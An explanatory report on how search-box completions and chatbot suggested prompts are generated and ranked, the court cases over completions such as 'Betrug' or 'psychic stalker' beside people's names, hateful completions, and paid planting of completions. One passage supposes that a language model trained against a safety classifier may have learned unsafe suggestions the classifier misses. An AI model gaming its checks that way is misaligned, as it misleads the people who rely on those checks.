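# How autocomplete and suggested prompts steer users toward harmful content

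## What search and chatbot suggestions are and how they are produced

Search engines, social media apps and AI assistants offer suggestions, which are queries or prompts that the user has not written. Someone who types "best star trek" into Google may see "best star trek series" in the list below the box, and someone who opens a chatbot may find three ready-made questions on the screen. Suggestions save typing, catch spelling mistakes and help people who have only a vague idea of what they want. They can also lead people to hateful, sexual, false or dangerous material that they never asked for, though developers usually don't intend this. Courts, researchers and regulators have dealt with such cases since the early 2010s, first in search boxes and later in chatbots.

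### The kinds of suggestion

A completion finishes or rewords what the user has begun to type in a search box. The text typed so far is called the prefix. For the prefix "driving te", the box might offer "driving test booking". Google calls its completions "predictions". In the Microsoft paper *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation*, Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) prefer "autosuggestion" because the list can include rewordings as well as strict continuations.

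A related search appears after the user has searched. For example, the results page for "standing desk" might link to "standing desk exercises". An untyped suggestion appears before the user types anything, like the trending searches Google lists below its search bar. TikTok attaches search phrases to videos. Business Insider reported that TikTok had added a phrase combining a creator's name with "rehab" to the creator's comic video about inviting a new partner to a party.

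AI assistants have added two more kinds of suggestion. A suggested prompt is a ready-made question or instruction that the user can send with one tap, such as "What anime conventions will be held this year?" A follow-up offer is a sentence at the end of a chatbot's answer that proposes a next step the user can accept by replying "yes", such as "Would you like me to turn this into a packing list?"

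One product often contains several kinds of search suggestion. *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest* (Mahabal, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists four: completions, "search guides" that refine a search already made, recommended searches shown among the images, and recommended searches sent by email. An unsafe query can appear in any of them, so Pinterest uses a single safety service to check queries for all four.

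### How a search box completes a query

The classic autocomplete system starts from the query log, a record of what earlier users searched for. *Efficient and Effective Query Auto-Completion* (2020) describes eBay's version, which draws on several million past queries, each with a score that depends on how often people searched for it. The system includes only queries that return results.

Developers can also build completions without a query log. In *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, Hiemstra (2020) built them from anchor text, the clickable words of links on web pages, and tested them against completions from an old AOL query log. Each method scored 1 if it listed first the query a person went on to enter, 0.5 if it listed it second, and so on. After one typed word, the log did slightly better, averaging 0.271 against 0.251. After two words, anchor text did better, averaging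 0.415 against 0.354. The test was small (952 queries), and people can plant links as well as queries, but it shows that a usable search box can run without suggesting its users' past searches.

Next the system matches candidates to the prefix. In the simplest case, it keeps every logged query that begins with the typed characters. If a long or unusual prefix matches nothing, some systems assemble a completion from parts. One method in *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020) takes the last word of the prefix, finds the most frequent endings that start with it, and attaches them to the preceding words. In a 2020 blog post, Google gave the example of a user typing "the name of the thing at the front". Few people have searched for that, but many have searched for "the front of a ship", so the system can still supply the final words. Google says that completions reflect real searches,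 and most do, but a completion assembled this way may be a query that nobody has ever typed.

Ranking comes third. The basic method, which researchers call MostPopularCompletion, simply counts. Let f(q) be the number of times query q occurs in the log, and let C(p) be the set of logged queries that begin with prefix p. Then

score(q | p) = f(q) / Σ f(q′), where the sum runs over every q′ in C(p).

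The score is the number of times the query q appears in the log divided by the number of logged queries that begin with the prefix p. The scores for one prefix add up to 1, so each estimates the chance that a person who has typed p will enter q. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) divides by the size of the whole log instead, which shrinks all the scores for a prefix by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

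Real systems adjust this count. Google's help page lists the language of the query, the user's location, trending interest and the user's past searches as factors. Someone typing "driving test" in Ontario sees different places suggested than someone in California, and sees the Canadian spelling "centre". After a big win, a query about one basketball game can rank above the team's name, even though more people search for the team over the year. For YouTube, Google's *Find videos faster* also lists the videos that a signed-in user has watched. Because two people who type the same letters may see different suggestions, a screenshot of a shocking completion is weak evidence of what everyone else saw.

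Automated systems then filter out candidates that seem violent, sexual, hateful or dangerous. At Google, staff remove those that slip through, along with close variants. This suppression removes only the completion, so the user can still type the query and get results. The system has to show the remaining suggestions between keystrokes. eBay's system can serve about 135,000 requests a second on one 80-core machine.

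Hazen and colleagues warn that outsiders can push a query into the list by submitting it in bulk, and that rare prefixes are the most exposed because few genuine queries compete. In a hypothetical case, the formula would give a query planted 30 times a score of 0.6 if the prefix had 20 genuine searches, but only about 0.0015 if it had 20,000.

### How a completion can feed itself

When a user selects a completion, the search engine logs it as another search. Hiemstra describes a "destructive feedback loop" in which the search engine shows an offensive query, some users select it merely because it confuses or stuns them, and their selections become training data for the next version. Hiemstra argues this from the design of such systems and did not measure it.

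Suppose a search log holds 1,000 queries that begin with "harbour bridge": 500 about the toll, 260 about cracks and 240 about the walkway. The search box has room for two completions, so it shows "toll" and "cracks". Each week another 1,000 people type the prefix, with the same mix of intentions. But "cracks" is an alarming word, so 100 of the people who came for the toll and 100 of those who came for the walkway select it instead. The log therefore gains 400 searches about the toll, 460 about cracks and 140 about the walkway each week.

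| Query (invented figures) | Count at start | Score | Count after week 1 | Score | Count after week 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour bridge toll | 500 | 0.500 | 900 | 0.450 | 2,500 | 0.417 |
| harbour bridge cracks | 260 | 0.260 | 720 | 0.360 | 2,560 | 0.427 |
| harbour bridge walk | 240 | 0.240 | 380 | 0.190 | 940 | 0.157 |

By the fifth week, "cracks" ranks first, although only 26% of people each week came to ask about cracks. If the completion diverts the same 200 people each week, its score levels off at 0.46. It rises further only if ranking first attracts extra clicks.

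The loop occurs only if the system counts a selected completion the same as a fully typed query and some of the people who select it would not have typed it anyway. If everyone who chose "cracks" had already intended to search for it, the log would gain 260 such searches per 1,000 and the score would stay at 0.26. Experiments are needed to determine whether completions divert people.

A system can record whether the user typed or selected each query and give selections a lower weight. A weight of zero would be too low, because the people who did want to read about cracks will mostly select the completion to save typing. Those selections would not count, so a useful completion would fall in the ranking while it was displayed. A better correction is to withhold the completion from a small random group and count what those people type. In the example, this would give the true figure, 26%. Google's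 help page does not say how the company counts selected completions.

### Suggestions written by a language model

A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, can write a suggestion from scratch. In search boxes, the advantage is that more of the prefixes users type get a completion. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple for searching mobile apps. For each prefix, the system gathers past queries and matching items from the catalogue, puts them into a prompt, and has a model write the whole list of completions at once. On 50,000 sampled prefixes, weighted by traffic, the older log-based system offered at least one completion 84.6% of the time, and the larger version of the new model did so 93.0% of the time.

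The share of lists that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe also rose, from 0.37% to 0.65%. Part of the increase comes from there being fewer empty lists. If empty lists were counted as safe, the rates among non-empty lists are about 0.44% and 0.70%, so most of the gap remains. The true gap may be wider, because the same classifier supplied part of the reward in training, and the model could have learned to produce unsafe suggestions that the classifier misses.

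*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a live chatbot from Alibaba's Qwen unit produces suggested prompts. The model receives the user's latest message, the assistant's answer and the earlier conversation, and writes three short follow-up questions. In one version of its instructions, it first fills in a form on the user's situation, likely motives and the points the answer left open, so the suggestions are based on a guess about the user.

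Training went in two stages. First the team fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples drawn from four weeks of real conversations, with candidate questions that a model had written and human annotators had helped to check. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out suggestions and a reward score shifts it towards the better ones. For each suggestion the reward was

r = 0.6 × (passes the quality checklist) + 0.4 × (predicted chance of a click).

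The first term is 1 if a second model judges that the suggestion meets every item on the checklist, and 0 otherwise. The second is a click prediction from a small model that the team trained on past clicks. A separate reward favours sets of three that cover different needs. A suggestion that passes the checklist scores at least 0.6 and one that fails scores at most 0.4, so predicted clicks can change the order among passing suggestions but can't lift a failing one above them. The contents of the checklist therefore matter a great deal, and the items that Liu and colleagues print concern grammar, language, dates, form and relevance. Their separate standard for human graders does rule out pornography, politics, violence and illegal activity.

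Other assistants suggest prompts before the conversation begins. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, report that roughly 20% of users of a very large ByteDance assistant opened it and left without starting a conversation. Their system reads summaries of a user's past sessions, picks the interests the user seems most likely to return to, and writes opening questions about them. It learns to prefer lists of questions with high predicted engagement, meaning both clicks and the number of later sessions. The finished questions leaned further towards entertainment, psychology and similar easy topics than the interests the system started from. This shift isn't sinister, but it is a measured example of suggestions moving away from a user's interests towards topics the user is more likely to click on.

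Unlike log-based completions, such suggestions do not require an earlier user to have asked the question. The model may draw on a private conversation or on somebody else's post, in which case the suggestion can concern a person who never opened the assistant. These suggestions are also harder to check. A reviewer could in principle read every query in a log, but nobody can list a model's suggestions in advance, because the model composes a new question for each new context. Apple's system is a partial exception. It writes and stores lists for common prefixes beforehand, so staff could inspect those before any user saw them. For rare prefixes, a smaller model writes the list on the spot, in about a tenth of a second.

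Earlier users also influence suggestions through their clicks. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, trained a ByteDance assistant on 950,000 pairs of suggestions, one that a user had clicked and one that the same user had skipped. They describe a "virtuous cycle" in which better models yield better data for the next round. Hiemstra calls the same feedback loop destructive, and whether it helps or harms depends on what people click and why. To correct for users' tendency to favour the first suggestion, the ByteDance team kept only cases in which someone had skipped it for a lower one. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) likewise calibrates click data before training on it. Neither step removes the advantage a suggestion gets from being shown at all.

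Clicks are also an imperfect guide to what people like. Apple's team tested its model with and without a reward for past engagement. The model's lists scored better on predicted engagement with the reward, but human raters who compared lists side by side preferred the version without it. On a scale where 1 is a slight preference, they favored that version over the old system by 0.69 points, compared with 0.40 for the version with the reward.

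### Exposure, uptake and effect

The system raises the subject of a suggestion without being asked, so one can't judge the suggestion against a user's request, as one can with a chatbot's answer. Suggestions are also often written in the user's voice. For example, the instructions printed in *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) tell a model to write three options "from the user's perspective" and to broaden the topic whenever the user's aim is already clear and specific.

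Google has long resisted this description of its completions. In *How Google autocomplete works in Search*, it insists on calling them "predictions" because the feature is meant to help people finish a search they already intended, "not to suggest new types of searches". That is a reasonable account of the feature's purpose but a weaker account of what appears on the screen, since a list of several completions will nearly always include some that the user did not have in mind. Google's account also fits newer products badly. Its *A new era for AI Search*, from May 2026, promises "AI-powered suggestions that go beyond autocomplete", and Yin and colleagues want a good system to "actively lead the conversation".

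Because users don't ask for suggestions, withholding one also does less harm than refusing to answer a question. The user can still run the search by typing a few more letters, whereas a chatbot's refusal leaves them without an answer. Google gives this as its reason for being especially strict with people's names, even though it knows that it blocks some harmless completions. A developer can therefore withhold a doubtful suggestion on much weaker evidence than it would need to refuse a question.

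Assessing how much harm a bad suggestion does requires distinguishing exposure, uptake and effect, which are easily confused. Exposure means that the system showed someone the suggestion, uptake means that the person selected it, and effect means that it changed what the person believed or did. An audit, a systematic outside test that feeds a system chosen inputs and records the results, can establish what the system will show but not how many people saw it. Uptake is visible mainly in the company's own records. Establishing an effect requires comparing people who saw the suggestion with similar people who did not.

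Companies routinely run such comparisons, but usually to measure engagement. In ByteDance's test of opening questions, the click rate rose by 9.4% over the previous system, while the share of active users who started any conversation rose by only 0.13%. (The paper's tables give these lifts per thousand, but its abstract puts a percent sign on the click figure, making it ten times too large.) The two rates have different bases, so they don't show how many of the new clicks replaced messages people would have typed anyway. Liu and colleagues, whose trained model drew 48% more clicks than a version that relied on instructions alone, call clicks a proxy for engagement, not a measure of satisfaction, and none of these tests measured what users came to believe.

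Suggestions can also affect users who don't select them. Google acknowledges that people may read a completion as a statement of fact, and Hazen and colleagues cite the philosophers Miller and Record, who argue that suggestions can change both what people inquire into and what they believe. A user who sees a stranger's name beside the word "fraud" may think worse of that person, who then has a grievance even if the user never selects the suggestion.

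## Court cases over completions of people's names

People and companies sued Google after finding that autocomplete showed words such as "fraud", "scam" or "triad" beside their names. Judges had to decide whether a completion, which is only a few words without a verb, counts as a statement about the person. If it does, they also had to decide whose statement it is, because nobody at Google wrote it and the people who typed it earlier were only searching. Courts in Europe, Asia and Australia gave conflicting answers from 2009 onwards.

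### A German businessman, "fraud" and "Scientology"

R.S., as the judgment calls him, founded a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics. In May 2010 he noticed that google.de's suggested completions for his full name included "Scientology" and "Betrug", the German word for fraud. R.S. and his company said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that no search result linked him to either. They won an interim injunction within days, and the completions disappeared once the papers reached Google's contact in Germany. Google refused to accept the injunction as final, so the plaintiffs sued for a permanent order, their legal costs, and compensation for R.S.

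Two courts in Cologne rejected the claim. The appeal court held that such a completion tells a sensible user only that earlier users searched for the combination or that the words appear in linked pages. Both were true, so R.S. had to put up with them. The plaintiffs had submitted a survey of how the public understands completions, but it did not persuade the judges. The judges also declined to commission an expert survey, reasoning that they were average users themselves.

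Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that judgment on 14 May 2013 in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013) (case VI ZR 269/12). The court reasoned that "Scientology" beside a real person's name suggests a tie to the group. "Betrug" may not make a layperson think of a precise criminal offence, but it does suggest that someone has cheated another person in a morally blameworthy way. The court also considered how search engines choose completions. They offer the combinations that people have entered most often, in the hope that these will help, and they often do because they reflect real connections. Users therefore expect the added word to have something to do with the name, or at least think it possible. The court concluded that the completions implied "a factual link" between R.S. and the two terms, as translated in *German court orders changes to Google search hints*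 (Jordans, 2013).

The weakest step in the Bundesgerichtshof's reasoning is its inference that a helpful completion is also a factual one. "R.S. Betrug" ("R.S. fraud") is a helpful query for someone who has heard a rumour and wants to check it, and it may be popular only because the rumour is widespread. The Bundesgerichtshof cited no evidence of how people read completions, and neither did the Cologne judges, who relied on their own impressions.

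The court held that the completions were Google's own content, because Google's program had evaluated what users typed, formed the combinations and displayed them. Google therefore could not use the legal protection for companies that merely store or transmit other people's information.

Google was still not liable for every harmful completion. The court weighed R.S.'s rights against Google's freedom of expression and freedom to do business. The decisive point was that the implied statement was false, which the court had to assume at that stage from the plaintiffs' account. It also held that writing the software was a lawful business activity and that Google could be blamed only for failing to take adequate precautions. Checking every completion in advance would make a fast search box impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, so the duty to check normally begins when the operator learns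 of a violation. The operator must then also prevent such violations in future. The court said advance filtering might be necessary and feasible in some areas, such as child pornography. It sent the case back to Cologne to examine whether Google had breached this duty and whether R.S. should receive money, which German law grants only within narrow limits.

In a better-known German case, Bettina Wulff, the wife of former president Christian Wulff, sued Google in the Hamburg Regional Court in 2012 because it completed her name with "Prostituierte" (prostitute) and "Escort". *Rufmord 2.0* (Bahr 2012) reports that she argued the completions fed rumours about her past. The two sides settled out of court without a ruling, according to a January 2015 Spiegel report cited in Anne Cheung's *Defaming by Suggestion*. The suit made news across Germany, and readers who then searched for the rumour out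 of curiosity would have added to the search count that kept the completion on the list.

### "Arnaque", "escroc" and "truffa"

Paris courts had faced the same question since 2009. CNFDI, a private distance-learning college, objected to the completion "CNFDI arnaque" ("CNFDI rip-off"). In July 2009 a judge in summary proceedings sided with Google because the completion was based on real past searches. In December the Paris Court of First Instance heard the full case and ruled against Google. According to Country Index's *French Courts start ruling on Google Suggest*, the court found that "arnaque" was an insult under the press law of 1881 because it conveyed no fact that anyone could debate. The court held Google responsible because the company already excluded pornographic and violent terms and invited users to report others, and so controlled the list.

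Five days later, the Paris Court of Appeal chose a different remedy. The energy supplier Direct Energie had complained that Google's first suggestion for its name was "direct energie arnaque", and a lower court had ordered Google to delete it. The appeal court agreed that the completion damaged the company's reputation but cancelled the deletion order. It told Google instead to explain on its home page how it compiled the suggestions, because an ordinary user would not know that they came from other people's searches. If a completion means only "others have searched for this", as the Cologne judges later held, such a notice corrects the misunderstanding without removing any information. However, the notice helps only users who read it, and the damaging word still appears beside the company's name.

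In a third French case, *Eric S., Google c./ Lyonnaise de garantie* (2011), someone who typed "Lyonnaise de g" saw "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" ("crook") as the last of three suggestions. Google's lawyers argued that the phrase expressed no human thought and so could not be an insult. The Cour d'appel de Paris answered that Google's business is to circulate human thoughts and that an algorithm is only a way to organise and present them. It added that Google's filtering showed that its staff could intervene, and that the company had done nothing after the plaintiff's letter of 28 October 2010.

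A case dossier from AFJE (2015), a French association of company lawyers, lists a 19 June 2013 ruling in the same dispute by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. That ruling appears to have overturned the Paris judgment, so the 2011 reasoning is a poor guide to French law after June 2013.

A Milan court found Google liable in March 2011 over a completion containing "truffa", Italian for fraud. Dispute Resolution Germany's *Federal Supreme Court* (2013) notes that Google won a later Italian case in March 2013 and lost one in Japan a month later.

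### Hong Kong and South Australia

Common-law courts instead ask whether the defendant published the words, meaning that it took part in communicating them to a third person. Someone who plays a subordinate part, such as a bookseller or a library, is a secondary publisher and is not liable if they prove that they neither knew nor could reasonably have known of the defamatory words.

Albert Yeung, the founder of a Hong Kong entertainment and business group, sued Google over completions and related searches in English and Chinese. OCCRP's *Hong Kong* (2014) lists "Albert Yeung triad", "Yeung Sau Shing perverted" and "Yeung Sau Shing Sun Yee On", which includes the name of a criminal gang. Google asked the court to dismiss the case at the start, but Deputy Judge Marlene Ng refused in August 2014. She found a "good arguable case" that Google was a publisher, which is a low bar, and did not find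 Google liable. In October she gave Google leave to appeal in the Hong Kong High Court's *Dr Yeung, Sau Shing Albert v Google Inc* (2014), because courts in other countries disagreed widely.

As part of that argument, Google said there had been no real publication, because the only people known to have seen the words were acting for Yeung and had searched for them on purpose. It relied on *Bleyer v Google*, a New South Wales case over search results, in which the judge stopped a claim that rested on three known readers. Ng thought a court could infer a wider audience from Yeung's fame and from how commonly people look each other up on Google. The inference is reasonable, but it is still a guess, because only Google's records could show how many people saw the words.

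A case in South Australia ended in an award of damages. Janice Duffy, a health researcher in Adelaide, had consulted online psychics and then complained about some of them on a website called Ripoff Report. Other people posted accusations against her there. Google began to complete her name as "janice duffy psychic stalker", a phrase that also appears in the title of one of those posts. Users saw the accusation in the search box without seeing that it came from a complaints site. Duffy asked Google to remove the completion, but it did not.

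Justice Blue ruled for Duffy in October 2015. He held that it made no difference that the program had generated the words from earlier searches (Skinner, 2015, *Case Law, Australia*). He found that Google was a secondary publisher and became liable when it failed to remove the completion within a reasonable time after her complaint. Google had offered no evidence of how long a removal takes, and he set the reasonable time at about a month. Duffy received A$100,000, but the award also covered search results and the pages they linked to, so it does not show what damages the completion alone would have brought.

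The Full Court upheld the judgment in October 2017. Google had argued that, with billions of searches, it could not have intended to publish any particular text. Chief Justice Kourakis replied that Google "intended its search engine to do what it programmed it to do" (quoted in Tomlinson, 2017, *Case Law, Australia*). He was referring to the text under search results, but WILMAP's *Supreme Court of South Australia, Google Inc v Duffy [2017] SASCFC 130*, an entry in a Stanford database of such cases, confirms that Google was also liable for the completion. According to Bradshaw (2021), Google did not try to take the case to the High Court of Australia.

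### Whether completions only reflect what users type

Google made much the same defence in most of these cases. In Hong Kong, its counsel said the suggested words were "merely a true representation of user activity" and that Google had passed them on without judging whether they were correct.

The defence is partly right. No employee chose "psychic stalker" or knew about it before Duffy complained, and popular queries reflect what people are asking. But Ng pointed out that the features do not simply show all past searches. Google's algorithms measure popularity, then "aggregate and reconstitute" the material into a few keywords. The defence is weaker still for completions that the system assembled from parts, or that became popular partly because the system was already suggesting them. Even a perfect count would combine searches by people who believe an accusation with searches by people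 who doubt it or have just read about the lawsuit.

The French judges relied instead on Google's filtering, reasoning that a company that removes pornographic completions can also remove insulting ones. This shows that Google had the power to act, but as a test of liability it has the perverse result of giving a better defence to a company that filtered nothing. The German reasoning avoids this problem because it attributes the completion to Google on the ground that Google's program combined the words, whether or not anyone filters the list.

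It would still be odd to treat Google like a newspaper that prints an accusation. Cheung describes its role as "interactive", somewhere between active and passive, because the suggestions change with each letter the user types, and concludes that liability should follow a substantive complaint. That is close to what the German and South Australian courts decided. It is also the better answer to the point that no person wrote the words, because nobody at the company has made a decision about the completion until a complaint arrives and somebody chooses to leave it there.

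### The free-expression objection

Critics of these rulings worry that companies will use the law to hide warnings. The judge who first sided with Google in the CNFDI case called search engines "important tools for the free circulation of ideas and information", as translated in Techdirt's *French Court Forcing Google To Remove Word 'Scam' From Google Suggest* (2010). Techdirt added that people with real concerns about a scam should be able to see that others share them. A prospective student, for example, would want to know that many others had asked whether a college was honest.

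This objection is strongest against the French insult rulings. In the December CNFDI judgment, the court treated "arnaque" as an insult, so it did not matter whether the college had cheated anyone. In the German case, the claim depended on the statement being false. Yeung's suit shows why the truth of a suggestion matters. OCCRP notes that a court sentenced him to nine months in prison in 1981 for attempting to pervert the course of justice. "Yeung Sau Shing perverted" may well have come from people looking up that conviction, although someone who did not know about it would read the word quite differently.

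Truth is a weaker defence once a company has to act on a complaint. In *Duffy*, Google argued that it should be liable only if it knew or ought to have known that the words were false. Blue rejected this, so a search company that keeps a disputed completion risks being unable to prove the accusation at trial. Because deleting a completion has almost no downside for the company, it will tend to delete true ones along with false ones. Skinner reports a fear that plaintiffs could exploit this to silence legitimate criticism. Kourakis dissented on one point, holding that people who searched for Duffy had a legitimate interest in the information and that Google had behaved reasonably. The other two judges found that the evidence did not establish such an interest.

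The objection is weaker for completions than for search results, since anyone who suspects a scam can still type the word and find every article about CNFDI. Removing the completion only takes the hint away from people who had no suspicion. That hint has some value when it is true, but it comes without a source or any way to judge it, and the person named has no chance to reply.

### What a company must do after a complaint

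Google's counsel warned the Hong Kong court that "the entire basis of the internet will be compromised" if search engines had to audit what their users could find, as Carsten (2014) reported for Reuters. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted a milder version of this argument against checking everything in advance, but the argument gives little reason not to act on a complaint. In R.S.'s case, the completions no longer appeared once Google had received the injunction.

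A duty to remove completions after notice doesn't prevent the initial harm, because the person named must first discover the completion, and by then an unknown number of people have seen it. One removal may also not be enough. A bailiff found "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" on six national versions of Google, and Yeung's complaint covered two languages. The German rule handles this better than a duty only to delete, because it requires the operator to prevent similar violations after the first notice. Google's later policy on named people goes beyond what these courts required.

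The notice rule still applied to ordinary search results in 2023, when an Australian court again found Google liable as a secondary publisher, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's note *Defamatory Google search results make it liable once again*. Under the German reasoning, a company would have a weaker defense if a language model wrote its suggestions, because it could no longer point to earlier users who had typed the words. But the remedy would be harder to carry out. Google could remove "R.S. Betrug" from a list, but a model can make the same accusation in different words for the next user, so the company would have to check each new suggestion against the complaints it had already received.

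## Hateful and false Google completions and the rules written after them

Everyone who sued Google over its completions had found their own name in them. A completion about Jews or women in general usually gives no single person grounds to sue, and such completions disappeared mainly after journalists printed screenshots of them. Google wrote most of its published rules on completions after such stories. In July 2024, people complained instead that a completion they expected was missing.

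### "Are jews evil"

On 4 December 2016, the British newspaper The Observer published an article by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who had typed "are jews" into Google. Google suggested "are jews a race?", "are jews white?", "are jews christians?" and "are jews evil?" Raicu recounts in *Autocompleted* (2017) that the first suggestion for "are women" was "are women evil?" and the first for "are muslims" was "are muslims bad?"

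Google said it acted within hours of hearing about the completions on the Friday before publication. According to CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016), the completions calling Jews and women evil had gone by Monday. "Are women equal to men", which the Guardian had also captured in a screenshot, seemed to have gone too. However, "are muslims" still produced "bad", and Google did not explain the difference.

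In May 2017, Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, repeated some of the searches. "Are jews" still had four completions, but "circumcised" had replaced "evil". "Are zoroastrians" also had four, and "are christians" had none. A few days later "are christians" had one, about eating pork. The search expert Danny Sullivan had told Cadwalladr that he thought Google stopped completing queries about religions in 2011. If it did, the block had lapsed, and the May results look more like separate fixes than one rule for all religions.

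A second query caused trouble that same December, although its wording was harmless. Google completed "did the hol" to "did the holocaust happen", and the top result for that question was a page on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. Fortune (2016) pointed out that a search for "holocaust" alone led to Wikipedia and academic sites. The completion therefore led users to far worse results than a search for the topic itself. A filter that checks only for offensive words would miss this completion because it contains none, and a student could reasonably type the same question.

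There is some evidence that removing the completion "are jews evil" changed what people searched for. The Antisemitism Policy Trust's *Hidden Hate*, a report on British searches, found that 10% fewer people searched for the phrase after the removal than in the previous year. The Trust concluded that Google had been leading people to make antisemitic searches they might not otherwise have made. This is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The newspaper stories may also have prompted curious readers to type the phrase, which would hide part of the removal's effect. Even if the removal caused the whole 10% fall, about nine in ten of the searches continued without the completion.

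In February 2018, Wired found that Google still produced "a range of awful autocomplete suggestions" about gender, race, religion and Hitler. Slashdot excerpted the article in *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Vile Suggestions*.

### YouTube's completions for "how to have"

In late November 2017, dozens of users reported that when they typed "how to have" into YouTube, which Google owns, it suggested "how to have s*x with your kids". BuzzFeed News got the same result on several devices in private browser windows, which ignore a user's past searches. This is better evidence that many people were seeing the suggestion than a single screenshot would be.

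YouTube removed a completion that it called an "awful autocomplete result". When 9to5Google tried again, the third completion was about sex in school. According to the BBC's *YouTube investigates 'disturbing' autofill results* (2017), none of the videos behind the completions showed child abuse.

Journalists suspected that somebody had planted the phrase. NPR's *Is YouTube's Algorithm Endangering Kids* (2017) quotes BuzzFeed's theory that "motivated trolls" could have searched for it often enough to push it into the list. The BBC quoted a similar view that the results were "very specific" and might come from a coordinated campaign to embarrass YouTube. The timing fits this theory, since YouTube had been under attack for the previous week over sexual comments on children's videos, and large brands had withdrawn their advertising.

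But both theories were guesses by people outside YouTube. Many queries begin with "how to have", so a planted phrase would have had to compete with many genuine searches. YouTube could have checked its query log for a sudden burst of searches from a few sources, but it said only that it was investigating.

### How outsiders plant completions

Commercial planting of completions is much better documented. Wang, Mi and colleagues, in *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), looked for them on Google, Bing and Yahoo without access to any company's query log. For the query "online backup free download", for example, Google suggested "strongvault online backup free download". Strongvault was a program that installed adware and hijacked the user's browser.

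Their detector first compares the wording of the typed text with that of the completion. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and then calculates how close the two phrases are on a scale from 0 to 1. Known planted completions averaged 0.56 and genuine ones 0.67. Those averages are too close to separate the two groups, so the detector also checks for rare words and for any single word that fits badly with the rest. "Strongvault" is both rare and a poor fit.

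The detector then runs a search for each suspicious completion and compares the results with those for the original query. The brand Norton appeared often in the results for "online backup free download", so "norton online backup free download" is a believable completion. Strongvault did not appear even in the top 100 results. The overlap between the two lists of websites averaged 0.08 for planted completions and 0.33 for genuine ones. Because the wording check came first, the team had to run searches for only about 1% of the completions.

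The team trained the detector on 300 genuine completions and 150 planted ones that companies selling the service had posted to advertise their work. In tests on these examples, 96% of the completions it flagged were planted, and it caught 96% of the planted ones.

For the main study, the team started with about a million popular search terms and 900 terms about gambling and medicines. They collected completions for these every day from February to May 2017, then fed the completions back in to get more. This produced 114 million query-completion pairs, and the detector flagged about 460,000 of them. Wang and colleagues also report 383,000 planted suggestions. This number is probably lower because one completion can appear under several queries.

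The planted share was 0.48% on Google, 0.37% on Bing and 0.2% on Yahoo. On Google, a planted completion stayed in the list for 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for a genuine one.

At least a fifth of the planted completions promoted things like gambling or malware. For 5.6% of them, the first 20 search results included a hacked or malicious website. Others promoted payday lenders, whose ads Google had banned from its results. Many promoted obscure businesses, such as a small web host or a law firm.

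Planting a suggestion was also cheap. Sellers charged roughly $300 to $2,500 a month and used software or hired workers to search for the client's phrase repeatedly. The researchers bought one such campaign for a phrase of their own, and within a month it ranked first in the list of suggestions. They recorded only about five visits a day, from a total of 78 places, to the website they had set up for the phrase. They do not say how many genuine searches it was competing against.

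AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* (2020) reports that some companies use the same trick to push down an unwelcome completion, paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to search for other terms.

The 0.48% is an estimate of the share of completions that look planted. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 flagged pairs by hand and judged 95.4% of them correct, but they had no logs showing who made the searches, and they acknowledge that a flagged completion is hard to verify. A burst of searches by a small firm's real customers might look much the same as a planted completion.

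The method is also of little use for studying hateful completions, because it is designed to find obscure products that have no natural place in the results, and "are jews evil" doesn't advertise a product. The study shows that planting works and that people do it on a large scale, but it doesn't establish whether anyone planted the phrases found in 2016 and 2017.

### Completions from web pages instead of searches

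In 2020, Hiemstra proposed building completions from the text of links on web pages instead of from the query log, which is the target of people who try to plant completions. Google's completions for George Floyd, whom Minneapolis police officers had killed that May, prompted the proposal. Floyd's death had become a target for disinformation, though Hiemstra says it would be hard to prove that anyone had manipulated those completions.

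For the test, Hiemstra took the link text from about half a billion English web pages collected in 2009 and kept every phrase that occurred at least 15 times. This left 46 million possible completions, compared with 3.3 million from the AOL query log. The link text gave worse completions for short prefixes. After three letters, completions from the query log scored about twice as high as those from the link text (0.135 against 0.066), and users would have to type about one more letter to get equally good completions from the link text.

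Typing one extra letter is a small inconvenience on a keyboard, though a bigger one on a phone. Losing up-to-date suggestions may be a bigger drawback, because people search for a news event before many websites have linked to pages about it.

Hiemstra measured how well each method predicted what people would type, but left counting the offensive or false completions to future work. The web contains plenty of hateful pages too. Planting would probably become harder, since Wang and colleagues assume that spreading text across many reputable websites takes more effort than faking searches. But they also found that planters were already doing something similar. Nearly 3,000 hacked websites contained the planted phrases, and another 120,000 pages on free web hosts looked like spam made to support them.

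### Google's written rules

Google kept using the query log and added rules about which completions may appear. The oldest rule that can be dated covers people's names. In June 2016, Google (2016) said that its system avoids completing anyone's name with "offensive or disparaging" terms. It said it had made the change "a while ago", and later dated the policy to 2016.

After the criticism that December, Google tested a link for reporting offensive completions with a small share of users, as described in Search Engine Land's *Google is testing a new way to report offensive Autocomplete suggestions*. On 25 April 2017, Google launched the reporting tool and published its removal policy. It also changed how it ranked results, partly to keep Holocaust denial from reaching the top again. Google estimated that about 0.25% of its daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading material,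 which amounts to billions of searches a year, since Google handles trillions.

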